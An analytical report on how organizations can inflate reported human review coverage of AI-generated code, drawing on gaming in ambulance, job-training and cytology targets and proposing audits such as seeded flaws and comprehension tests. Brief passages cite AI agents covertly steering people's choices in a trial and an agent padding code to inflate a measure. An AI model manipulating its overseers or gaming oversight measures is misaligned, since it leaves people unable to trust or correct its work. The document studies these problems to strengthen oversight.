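Falsifying records was a minority practice, and its measured effect on ambulance performance was modest. The rules allowed the Scottish exclusions and the American exit dates, and both greatly changed the reported results. Staff who would never alter a record may see nothing wrong with using an option the rules give them. A few cases can't establish a general pattern, but they are worrying for review coverage, because an organization that writes its own rules can split work, accept batch approvals and exempt categories without falsifying anything.

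### The conditions under which gaming appears

The most obvious condition for gaming is high stakes. English chief executives could lose their jobs for missing a key target, and American agencies could lose bonuses. Performance on less urgent ambulance calls, which had no eight-minute target in the star ratings, hardly changed. Bevan and Hamblin argue that managers would probably ignore any measure that gave them no reason to game it. On this view, any target strong enough to work will lead to some gaming, and a government that sets one should plan for it.

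Scotland's hospitals faced no comparable penalties, yet the country's published lists left out more than a quarter of waiting patients, so a flattering count can arise without severe penalties. Political embarrassment may have been enough pressure, or officials may have thought the exclusions were reasonable.

AI developers do not yet appear to face penalties for low review coverage. That would change if governments or customer contracts required a minimum level of human review. A company can also create pressure itself by judging managers on their coverage.

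Control over the definitions matters at least as much, and it is the condition that review coverage meets most completely. Ambulance trusts decided what counted as life-threatening, and training agencies decided when a trainee had left. Organizations that report review coverage usually have more freedom than either, because they choose the unit, the credit rule and the population. They also own the software that applies those choices.

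Weak auditing allowed English trusts to keep gaming their targets, but exposing the gaming didn't always stop it. The regulator had found the Wiltshire ambulance service among the worst offenders in altering response times. Its control room staff still manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after that finding and after at least two changes of leadership.

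Outside audits of AI review coverage are rare, but software can record who opened an item, for how long, and when they approved it. An auditor with access to those logs would have far better evidence than inspectors had from handwritten ambulance times. The logs are much less useful if the company decides which ones the auditor sees.

Performance close to a threshold also encourages gaming. A dispatcher can plausibly record a response time of 8 minutes 20 seconds as 7 minutes 59, but can't do the same with 25 minutes. Job-training agencies had the most reason to hold back unemployed trainees when the agencies' results were just above the standard. A team with 78% review coverage and a target of 80% could reach the target by reclassifying a few items, and probably nobody would ask about it.

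Being far below the target does less to prevent manipulation of review coverage, though, because some changes take almost no effort at any scale. An ambulance service would have to alter thousands of recorded response times to turn a poor record into an excellent one, whereas a software team can do it with one batch approval.

### How far the comparison reaches

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer gaming a review coverage target, so the concern rests on analogy and incentives. The lack of cases is not very reassuring, because few developers are known to have such a target, and even in a heavily inspected health service people often discovered gaming by accident. Without documented cases, nobody can yet say how common the problem is or how many percentage points it adds to reported coverage.

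The closest evidence from software is mildly encouraging. The company that set out to double its merged pull requests seems to have done so largely by producing more code, rather than by splitting it into smaller pull requests. But engineers with AI tools could meet that target by doing what they already wanted to do. Reviewing 80% of the code would take time they don't have, so they would be more tempted to change what is counted.

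LSE concludes from Bevan's research that targets with penalties can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, as with hospital waiting times. Where a target can only be a stand-in for what matters, as in policing, gaming may make performance worse. A shorter wait benefits the patient directly, even if the hospital cut it only to protect its star rating. Review coverage is a stand-in, because a recorded approval benefits nobody unless the reviewer examined the work.

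## How to test a reported coverage figure

An outsider can rarely watch the reviewers to check a claim that people reviewed 80% of an organization's AI-produced work. But workflow software usually records each item's size, who approved it, and when it was submitted and approved. Splitting, batch sign-off and exclusion each leave a different pattern in these records.

### What to look for in the records

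| Change in the count | What it leaves in the records | Possible innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Smaller items, more items for the same output, clusters just below size limits | A new style guide, or a month of small repairs |
| Batch sign-off | Many approvals at the same moment, review speeds that nobody could reach | One verified script produced all the items, or a reviewer read them earlier and approved them together |
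| Exclusion | A gap between the reported population and an independent record, such as merge or usage logs | Generated files, or work that the report never claimed to cover |

To detect splitting, an auditor needs a measure of output other than the number of items. Lines of code will do for a rough check, although AI systems may write more of them for the same task. Where review requirements depend on size, a sharper test is to look for changes clustered just below the limit. Suppose a company makes 80 changes a month of 41–50 lines and 70 of 51–60 lines. It then exempts changes of up to 50 lines from full review, and the numbers become 130 and 20. There is no natural reason for changes to become rare at 51 lines, just as there was none for ambulance responses to become rare at eight minutes.

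Shared timestamps are the easiest sign of batch sign-off to find and to avoid, since a script can approve one item every few minutes. Review speed is harder to disguise. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) counts a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. The example team was reviewing about 490 lines an hour from the start, already rushed by that standard, so it is safer to compare a team with its own past than with a fixed limit. The auditor also needs to know when the reviewer opened the item, because a 900-line change that sat unopened for five hours looks carefully reviewed if judged only by its submission and approval times.

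An auditor can detect excluded work only by comparing the reported population with a record that the reporting team doesn't control. For software, the obvious record is the merge log, which lists every change that joined the shared code. For work that never passes through the merge log, such as an agent's edits to a live database, the auditor can use server logs or the AI supplier's bills. If a company's AI usage triples while its reported population stays flat, the company should be able to explain why.

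This check is harder when the figure covers only "AI-written" work, because someone has to identify that work. Bodkin and colleagues looked for notes that AI tools leave in saved edits, the tools' own accounts, and branch names typical of the tools. They found such markers in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, but call this a minimum. Some tools leave no marker by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the markers. A company that relied on these markers could therefore leave much of its AI-written code out of the population without exempting any of it.

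### An audit of the example team

The example team first reported 40% coverage and could raise that to 80% in three ways, with its reviewers still spending 20 hours. In this table, the batch is 40 small items, and the exclusion leaves out the 50 small items that nobody read.

| | Before | Splitting | Batch sign-off | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported coverage | 40/100 = 40% | 240/300 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
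| Minutes per credited item | 30 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Reported items per 1,000 lines | 5 | 15 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Most approvals at one moment | 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Credited lines per hour | 488 | 488 | 538 | 488 |
| Reported items as a share of the merge log | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

No single check finds all three ways of changing the count. Calculating the minutes of review per credited item reveals splitting and batch sign-off, while comparing the report with the merge log reveals only excluded items.

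Lines per hour is a nearly useless measure of haste here. Splitting items doesn't change it, and a batch of small items adds so few lines that the speed rises by only 10%. The speed would double if the batch instead contained the ten large unread items and 30 small ones.

Average review time can also mislead. After the batch sign-off, the average was 15 minutes per item, but 40 items had averaged 30 minutes and the other 40 were approved together with one click. An auditor should therefore check the time spent on each item, and especially how many credited items nobody opened.

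A fall in review time to five minutes per item might only mean that the team had a week of small tasks, in which case the items would belong to many different tasks. If 21 of them share an author, a date and a task number, they are more likely to be one large change split into pieces.

### Recalculating under last period's rules

Teams that drift toward a target will probably use a little of each method, which makes every trace fainter. Suppose the example team again produces 100 items the following week, and people again review 40 of them in 20 hours. This time the team makes three changes:

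- It splits five reviewed large items into five pieces each, which gives 60/120, or 50%.
- It signs off 12 unread small items as a batch, which gives 72/120, or 60%.
- It leaves 30 other unread small items out of the total, which gives 72/90, or 80%.

Credited items now get about 17 minutes each, and the merge log has 120 items while the report has 90. An auditor might accept an excuse for either, but recalculating the new week's coverage under the old week's rules gives a result that is harder to explain away. The auditor puts the 30 missing items back, removes credit for the 12 that nobody opened, and counts the pieces of each original change as one item, reviewed only if people reviewed every piece. Coverage is then 40 of 100 items, or 40%, so the whole gain of 40 points came from the counting. If reviewers had also read five more of the original items, the recalculated figure would be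 45%, and five points of the gain would come from more review.

The three changes together add 40 points to coverage, but the share attributed to each depends on the order in which the auditor undoes them. Undoing them from last to first attributes 20 points to the exclusion, 10 to the batch and 10 to the splitting. If the auditor undoes the splitting first, coverage drops only from 80% to 74% (52/70), so splitting appears to account for about six points.

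Recalculation shows what changed between two periods, but not whether the old rules were sound. If the team had always left automated accounts out of its total, they would be missing from both weeks, and recalculation would not reveal the omission. The comparison with an independent record is still necessary.

### The same tests on public data

Anyone can try this kind of audit on real work in public code repositories, and a study by Bodkin and colleagues provides the material for one. It covers 224 organizations. The study includes every accessible public repository from 179 AI developers, but only repositories on AI topics from 45 larger organizations, because much of their code has nothing to do with AI.

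Only a formal review by another person counts, and it has to come within eight weeks of the pull request's creation, because older work would otherwise have had longer to collect reviews. Changes that authors merged themselves stay in the total. The study also assigns each pull request to the quarter of its creation, so a team can't move an unreviewed one into the next quarter by merging it late. (A team could still remove it from the count by waiting more than eight weeks, but over 97% of reviews, comments and merges happened within that time in the two quarters where the researchers checked.)

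The quarterly rates below combine their monthly figures. "High-volume accounts" are the study's 42 "fleet operators".

| Merged pull requests | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 70.5% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 22% |
| All except high-volume accounts | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| All | 76% | 69% |

The last two rows show how much an exclusion can matter in real data. Over more than two years, review coverage fell by about seven points with the 42 accounts included but hardly changed without them. These accounts made up 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in the spring of 2026, so excluding them matters much more than it did. Bodkin and colleagues rightly report them separately. A company that excluded such accounts without saying so could claim that its coverage was steady.

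Changes in which repositories were counted also explain most of the fall in coverage among the high-volume accounts. The researchers recalculated the rates for a constant panel of 332 repositories that were active in every quarter. In this panel, coverage for the high-volume accounts fell from about 49% in early 2024 to 34% two years later, then recovered to 46% in the spring of 2026.

By the spring of 2026, however, three-quarters of these accounts' pull requests were in repositories outside the panel, where people reviewed only about 14% of them. The lower overall rate therefore came mostly from new or irregularly active projects with little human review, and much less from a decline in review at established projects. The full population is still the right measure of how much of the accounts' work goes unreviewed, because unreviewed code is no safer in a new project. The panel is better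 for checking whether the same projects changed their habits.

### Why the gap between AI and other work disappeared

Weighting changes the result in a similar way. In the pooled figures, which count every pull request equally, AI-assisted work had a lower review rate than other work (71.2% compared with 78.8% in June 2026). Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the repositories' own rates, weighting each repository by its number of regular contributors. This gave June rates of 78.1% for AI-assisted work and 78.2% for other work.

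In an invented example, one project has 20 regular contributors and reviews 80% of its changes, and another has two and reviews 50%. Neither treats AI-assisted changes differently from ordinary ones. The large project merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-assisted ones, and the small project merges 100 of each.

| | Ordinary changes | AI-assisted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every change counts equally | 770/1,000 = 77% | 130/200 = 65% |
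| Weighted by contributors | (20 × 80% + 2 × 50%)/22 = 77% | (20 × 80% + 2 × 50%)/22 = 77% |

The pooled 12-point gap arises only because the small project, which reviews less of everything, produces half of the AI-assisted changes. Weighting by contributors reduces the small project's influence, and the gap disappears. The published data fit this explanation but don't prove it for every project.

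The pooled rate shows what share of AI-assisted changes went in without review, which was almost three in ten in June 2026. The weighted rates are better for checking whether people who work on the same project review AI-assisted changes less often, and they give little reason to think so. An organization could report whichever rate looked better, so an outsider should ask for both.

### Fewer comments need not mean less attention

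In the same study, human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, while coverage of work without detected AI use hardly changed. This seems like the pattern an auditor would expect if reviewers were approving more and reading less. But the monthly counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish also let an auditor calculate averages per reviewed pull request.

| | Early 2024, no AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
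|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

For work without detected AI use, comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, while the average pull request became 65% longer. The decline in comments per line therefore came more from longer pull requests than from fewer comments. In June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests drew as many comments as the others, but fewer per line because they were longer.

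Whether longer changes should draw more comments depends on what the extra lines contain. The line counts include generated files, which nobody normally comments on. The comment counts leave out the reviewer's closing summary and anything colleagues settle in conversation. An AI reviewer may also have pointed out the small mistakes before a person looked, leaving the person less to say.

Reviewers now leave fewer comments on longer changes, and some of them are probably skimming. An auditor can use comment counts to decide where to look more closely, but only a test of what reviewers catch can show whether they are paying less attention.

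### Whether coverage goes with fewer defects

If high coverage reliably meant fewer faults in the finished product, an outsider could worry less about how closely people read. The best-known early study of whether it does, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014), examined four releases of three open-source projects, long before AI agents wrote much code. For each software component, it measured the share of changes that were reviewed (coverage) and how involved the reviewers were (participation). It then compared these with the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release, adjusting for factors including the component's size, complexity, earlier defects and number of authors.

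Components with lower coverage tended to have more defects in all four releases, but coverage added significant explanatory power in only two. In the models, low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component, and low participation with up to five. The researchers concluded that high coverage alone doesn't guarantee few defects, and that reviewer participation also matters.

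Even this modest result has not held up well. Krutauz and colleagues reran an extended version of the analysis on data McIntosh supplied, then applied it to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which variables the researchers kept. Models without review measures fitted the defects at least as well. A component's size, authorship and earlier defects were the main predictors of later defects.

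A further analysis suggested why review measures can seem to matter. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and such files keep having defects whether or not anyone discusses the next change. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their findings with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones. Bodkin and colleagues cite the 2014 study as evidence that participation in review predicts quality, a claim that now looks too confident.

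Review may still reduce faults. In three of the four releases from 2014, reviews covered more than 95% of changes, which left few unreviewed changes for comparison. Teams may also review risky code more carefully, which would hide any benefit. But an outsider can't treat high coverage or many comments as evidence that the product has few faults.

### Tests with seeded flaws

A more direct way to measure scrutiny is to plant known defects in the work and count how many the reviewers catch. If an auditor plants 20 defects and reviewers find 12, the detection rate is 60%. Coverage doesn't measure this, because a reviewer adds the same amount to R whether they catch every defect or none.

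The test also remains reliable when a team changes what it counts, but only if the auditor places the flaws well. Suppose the example team's reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in any code they read and none in the rest.

| Where the auditor places the flaws | Before | Splitting | Batch sign-off | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lines of all merged code | 29% caught | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Random items in the reported population | 24% | 48% | 24% | 48% |
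| Random credited items | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

If an auditor places flaws in random lines of all merged code, the detection rate is 29% in every column (0.4875 × 0.6), because people read 48.75% of the lines however the team counts them. If the auditor instead draws from the team's own list of items, splitting and exclusion double the detection rate, just as they double coverage. Placing flaws only in credited items is a good way to expose batch sign-off, but it can't reveal that much of the work never reached a reviewer.

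Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that comes close to the first row. They would place seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker, across all AI agent activity in a company, and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors stopped 90 of 100 flaws, the test of the human reviewers would rest on the other ten. To learn much about the reviewers, an auditor would also have to send some flaws past the monitors deliberately.

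Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the people who check what those reviewers flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

The same method can test whether people exercise judgment over larger decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest having AI agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and recording how many of them people reject. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor. That is worrying, although the figure alone doesn't show how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent.

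### What airports and laboratories have learned

Other fields have used seeded tests for years. US clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. FEDweek describes airport software that adds fake guns and explosives to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

HSToday reported that airports in the program failed to submit complete results in every year that federal auditors examined, from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (2016), recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete results, and has since marked this as done. Anyone who reports a detection rate should also disclose how many test results are missing, since a site with poor scores has little reason to submit them promptly.

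Projected images test whether a screener recognizes a weapon on a screen, but not whether someone could avoid the screen altogether. Covert tests, in which a person tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint, cover more of the process. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), the watchdog for the TSA's parent department, ran such tests at eight airports using auditors with no special training, and called the results "disappointing and troubling". At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker quoted the office's finding that whole layers of security were missing. The detailed results are classified, which is sensible because they describe airport weaknesses, but the public can't check them.

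### When reviewers suspect a test

Reviewers tend to take more care when they think they are being tested, so seeded flaws probably make review look better than it is, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flaws when they suspect a test and 50% when they don't. If they recognize half of the seeded items as tests, the measured rate will be 70%, although they catch only 50% of the flaws in ordinary work.

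An auditor can look for this bias by comparing how long reviewers spend on seeded items and on ordinary ones of similar size and type. A much longer time on the seeded items suggests reviewers could tell which ones they were. The seeded flaws should also resemble the mistakes AI systems make. Flaws that are too obvious will make the detection rate too high, and unusually subtle ones will make it too low.

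Frequent testing might improve the review itself, because reviewers have a reason to read every item carefully when any of them could contain a seeded flaw. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automated advice. Any such improvement is real while the testing continues, but the results are then weak evidence about teams that nobody tests.

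Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. But each flaw takes work to prepare, and someone has to track every flaw and remove it before the code reaches customers. A company may reasonably refuse to plant hundreds of them in important software. The auditor could then use a separate copy of the code, but that would make the test easier to recognize.

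### What the checks cannot show

Even good logs record only what a reviewer did, not whether the reviewer understood the work. A file can stay open for 30 minutes while the reviewer is at lunch. A reviewer may also catch a seeded flaw by recognizing a familiar error, without understanding what the change does. Comprehension audits, in which the people responsible explain their work to an auditor, test understanding more directly.

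The records may also be incomplete. A merge log can show that 50 items are missing from a report, but commands an agent ran on a server that keeps no records will appear in neither.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish, because the example team's 210 small pieces would look the same in the records whatever the reason for the split. Timing may offer a clue, since an exemption added a week after a team misses its target deserves more scrutiny than a five-year-old one. But a missed target can also prompt an honest review of outdated rules. Stronger evidence would have to come from messages, meeting notes or the people involved.

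An auditor who assumes bad intent will often be wrong, as the English waiting-list checks showed. It is usually better to report the recalculated figure first and then ask for an explanation. The auditor can support a statement such as "Coverage was 40% under last quarter's rules" from the records, whatever the team intended.

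## Measures that do not rise when only the counting changes

Recalculating a figure under last period's rules exposes a change in counting after it has happened. An organization can also choose a measure that such a change can't raise in the first place. It has to meet three requirements:

- The figure doesn't move when a team splits an item into pieces.
- It doesn't move when someone copies one approval to many items.
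- It doesn't move when a team relabels items so that they leave the total.

Coverage by items fails all three. Coverage by lines stayed at 48.75% when the example team split its work, and a short proof shows why.

### Why the weights have to add up

Every item has a weight, such as 1, its number of lines, or the hours a proper review should take. Coverage is V/W, where V is the weight of the reviewed items and W is the weight of all items. When one item is split into pieces, d is the pieces' combined weight minus the original's weight.

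If people reviewed the original item and also review every piece, V and W both grow by d. Coverage changes by

(V + d)/(W + d) − V/W = d(W − V) / (W(W + d))

As long as some work is unreviewed, W − V is above zero, so the change is zero only if d is zero. If nobody reviews the item or its pieces, coverage goes from V/W to V/(W + d), which is also the same only if d is zero, unless coverage started at 0%.

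A coverage figure that stays the same however the work is split therefore needs additive weights, meaning that the weights of the parts always sum to the weight of the whole. Additive weights are also sufficient, because a split then changes neither V nor W.

When every item counts as 1, cutting an item into m pieces adds m − 1 to the total weight. Some less obvious weights have the same fault. The table shows what happens when a team cuts a 900-line change, with an estimated review time of six hours, into 21 pieces.

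| Weight | Whole change | 21 pieces together | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per item | 1 | 21 | 20 |
| Lines | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Lines, but at most 400 per item | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Estimated hours, divided among the pieces | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Estimated hours, rounded up to the next half hour | 6 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

A company might cap the lines counted per item so that one very large file doesn't dominate the total, or round hours up because its planning software does. Either rule would again give teams a reason to split reviewed work.

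Weights can also reflect risk, as long as they apply to lines of code rather than to whole pull requests. If each line of permission code counts as ten lines, a 100-line change with ten such lines weighs 190, whether the team submits it whole or in pieces. If the rule instead multiplies the weight of any pull request that touches permission code by ten, the same change weighs 1,000 when submitted whole but only 190 when the permission lines are in a separate pull request. A team could then raise its coverage by splitting the change and leaving all of it unread.

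Lines are additive but easy to inflate. An AI agent could add 5,000 lines of comments to changes that people review anyway. Coverage by lines would then rise to 14,750/25,000, or 59%, even if the reviewers scrolled past the comments. Hours estimated before the work starts don't grow when the agent writes more, but a team has an incentive to estimate high for the tasks it reviews and low for the rest. Setting the estimates before anyone knows which tasks people will review helps prevent this.

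### Evidence for each item and a fixed population

Additive weights do nothing about batch sign-off or exclusion, either of which can take the example team's coverage by lines from 48.75% to 97.5%.

To stop batch sign-off from raising the figure, the organization should give credit for an item only when it has evidence that someone examined that item. Copying an approval to 40 items creates no new evidence, so V stays the same. The evidence could be a comment, a test result, a short written explanation, or a log showing that the reviewer opened the final version. It can also support partial credit, so a reviewer who opens three of the ten files in a change earns credit for the lines in those three.

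File-opening logs are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake, because a script can open 40 files as easily as it can approve them. A written explanation is harder to fake convincingly, but it takes time the reviewer could have spent reading, and an AI system could write it. An organization might reasonably accept the logs for most work and ask for more evidence where a mistake would be serious.

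To stop exclusion from raising the figure, the organization should take the population from a record that the reporting team doesn't control, such as the merge log, and keep exempt work in the denominator. It can then list the exempt work separately. If the example team's rule exempts small items, its report for the week would be:

| | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 9,750 | 48.75% |
| Exempt and unread | 1,250 | 6.25% |
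| Not exempt and unread | 9,000 | 45% |

If the team later calls its ten unread large changes "experimental" and exempts them too, the reviewed share stays at 48.75%. The exempt share rises to 51.25%, so readers can see how much the new label covers.

This puts organizations with good exemptions at a disadvantage. A project with thousands of generated files will report a low reviewed share even if people check everything that needs checking. The team can explain why, but a manager comparing teams may not read the explanation. Judging teams only on work that isn't exempt would bring back the incentive to exempt more of it, and the example team would score 100% after the "experimental" exemption.

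### Weighted slides in cervical screening

American laboratories have long used weighted units of review in cervical screening. Cytotechnologists, who are trained to recognize abnormal cells, examine each smear slide under a microscope. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes how a 1987 newspaper report on "Pap mills" that rushed their slides led to a federal law the next year. A pathologist Paxton interviewed said that some laboratories had paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

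The law allows one person to screen at most 100 slides a day, over no less than eight hours. For someone who screens for fewer hours, the limit is

100 × hours / 8

The limit works out to 50 slides in four hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide, and it applies however little work there is. An inspector told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could in theory break the limit by screening that slide in four minutes. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reconsider it every six months.

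Then machines began to do part of the reading. Gagnon's *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) lists two devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003 and 2008. The earlier one picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, on each slide, and the later one picks out ten. The screener examines the whole slide by hand only after seeing something abnormal in those fields. The original labels allowed 200 slides a day on one device and 170 on the other.

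The labels didn't explain how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. Paxton reports that inspectors from the College of American Pathologists accepted up to 200 slides if the laboratory kept separate machine and manual records, while federal inspectors counted differently. The federal inspectors found laboratories counting inconsistently and asked the FDA to clarify.

The agency did so in July 2010. The weights come from the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A later FDA presentation, *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), converts them into minutes.

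| Review of one slide | Counts as | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of view only | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 | 4.8 |
| Fields of view, then whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 |

The weighted total may not exceed 100. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener handles exactly 100 slides of various kinds, which count as 80. The weights also show how generous the old label could be. If 40 of 200 machine-read slides needed a full review as well, the day's work would count as

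160 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.5 = 140

Under these weights, a slide that gets both reviews counts as the sum of the two, so a screener gains nothing by recording them separately. Dividing the day between employers doesn't help either, because the FDA adds the slides from each laboratory: 40 at one and 47.5 at another count as 87.5.

### What the slide count still gets wrong

The agreed weights were not necessarily accurate. Some people in the field told inspectors that a full review goes faster after the screener has seen the selected fields, so the two reviews together should count as 1, not 1.5. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing. Gutierrez calls the 100-slide limit a matter of expert consensus, though a later government study of 102 cytotechnologists found a median full-review time close to what the limit implies.

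Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights, starting from the median and updating them from the previous two to four weeks of work. This would suit people who work at different speeds. But a screener who began to rush would get lower weights and so be allowed to screen even more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range from the study, which would limit this problem but not remove it.

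New technology can also make weights out of date. In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, the average time per slide was 5.9 minutes with a microscope and 3.2 minutes with a digital system. Any organization that weights AI-produced work by review time would have to keep measuring that time as its tools change, and ask whether the faster reviews catch as much.

The weight of a slide also depends partly on the screener's own decision. Ordering a full review raises the weight from 0.5 to 1.5, so a screener close to the daily limit has a reason to call a doubtful slide normal. Elsheikh describes two trials in which screeners gradually increased their workload. Above 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, ordered fewer full reviews and missed more abnormal slides. Each trial had only three screeners, and neither shows that the counting rule caused the change,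 but the rule would also discourage full reviews.

According to Elsheikh (2012), a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended lower workloads, with laboratories averaging no more than 70 slides a day under the FDA's count. It also recommended that they review at least 15% of slides in full. This minimum discourages screeners from skipping full reviews, although they could meet it by fully reviewing easy slides.

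The limit also tends to become a target. The FDA warned laboratories never to treat it as an expected daily output. An inspector estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their personal limit, which suggests that few supervisors were adjusting limits to performance. Moriarty had heard rumors of owners who told staff to finish 200 slides before going home, but knew of nobody who did this.

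The same inspector said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff screening too many slides. He found the breaches himself with a calculator, because the laboratories' forms made it hard to take hours into account. When someone exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen all of that day's slides, which gives it a good reason to keep better records.

Moriarty still considers workload limits one of the main reasons screening has improved since 1988, and far more effective than testing individual screeners. That is one expert's judgment, and other rules changed at the same time.

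### A limit on credit per hour

The rules on slides limit how much work a person may do, whereas a coverage figure rewards an organization for how much its people have reviewed. A software company could still borrow the idea by limiting the credit a reviewer can earn in an hour.

Suppose the limit is 500 lines an hour. The example team's reviewers worked for 20 hours, so they can earn credit for at most 10,000 lines, which is 50% coverage by lines. Without the limit, signing off all 60 unread items would raise coverage to 100%. The limit is an easy way to guard against the largest distortions.

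The limit depends on an honest record of hours, and a company could raise the limit by listing people as reviewers while they do other work. No single speed suits every kind of code. Krutauz and colleagues call a review rushed above 200 lines an hour, and at that speed the team could earn credit for only 4,000 lines, or 20%. A company would have to choose the speed from evidence about what its reviewers catch. As with slides, it should make clear that nobody has to reach that speed.

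Even with a well-designed limit, coverage still reflects only the time and attention spent on review. People have proposed several measures that come closer to what review is supposed to achieve.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which outside auditors follow a company's research and choose one contribution, however many pull requests it spans. The auditors study it without telling the team and then call a meeting at short notice.

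The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles an oral exam. The team has to explain the design, the behavior of the code and the reasons for its decisions, and may not use AI to produce the answers. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. If the team fails, the company must pause releasing anything that depends on the contribution until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release.

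Changes in counting have little effect on such an audit. The auditors decide where a contribution begins and ends, so splitting it into more pull requests doesn't help, and a team can't answer the auditors' questions with a batch approval. Excluding work is harder to prevent, because auditors can't examine a project they don't know about. Bodkin and colleagues argue that frontier AI research needs so much computing power that a company would struggle to keep it out of its own records. This argument is persuasive for large training runs but less so for small changes to monitoring or security code.

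Audits take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would need two full-time auditors for about three months, with roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's (about 7 per audit). They had not yet run such a pilot.

The number of audits limits how low a failure rate they can detect. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. If all 17 audited contributions pass, the arithmetic used in acceptance sampling gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 16%.

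Teams could study just before the meeting or send whoever speaks most convincingly. The short notice is meant to prevent cramming. It also makes the assessment less predictable, which Bevan and Hood recommend as a protection against gaming. The auditors can also call in other contributors and look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it.

Pressure on the auditors is probably the more serious weakness, since they may depend on the audited company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that someone other than the company should choose the auditors.

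A pass also doesn't mean that the work is sound, because a team can understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues explicitly don't count an error of scientific judgment as a failure of understanding.

### Looking back at defects that review missed

Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", which examine what went wrong with AI-produced work and what kind of review it had received. A company would randomly sample pull requests, data analyses and training-run logs. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI assisted, what defects people found, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before the work went into use.

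These records would show whether review helps. If items in a batch sign-off have as many late defects as unreviewed items of similar risk, the sign-off probably didn't help, even if it raised coverage.

The headline figure is flawed, however, because Chan and colleagues define it as the proportion of outputs with defects, which depends on how a team divides its work. Suppose ten of the example team's 100 items contain one defect each. If the team cuts each of its 20 large items into 21 pieces, it has 500 items, but still only ten with a defect. The defect rate falls from 10% to 2% although the code is the same. Defects per 1,000 lines would be 0.5 before and after the split, so the defect rate needs additive weights too.

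A company could also improve its result by looking less hard for defects, or by recording them as minor faults or requested improvements. It could delay the analysis until the people involved have moved on. An outside group that defines the categories and rechecks a sample would make this harder.

Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives as the most demanding of their suggestions for tracking oversight. Companies would have to label which parts of each output AI produced and agree on what counts as a defect. Agreeing on defects is fairly simple for a program that crashes but difficult for a research paper whose error may emerge years later. Existing tests may also be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones. Even good retrospectives arrive late, so they are more useful for improving a review process than for deciding whether to release something tomorrow.

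### Detection rates and response times

Pistillo and colleagues prefer seeded-flaw tests to any ratio of human to AI work. They argue that such ratios are becoming uninformative because AI systems produce so much. In one mathematics project at OpenAI, about 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all.

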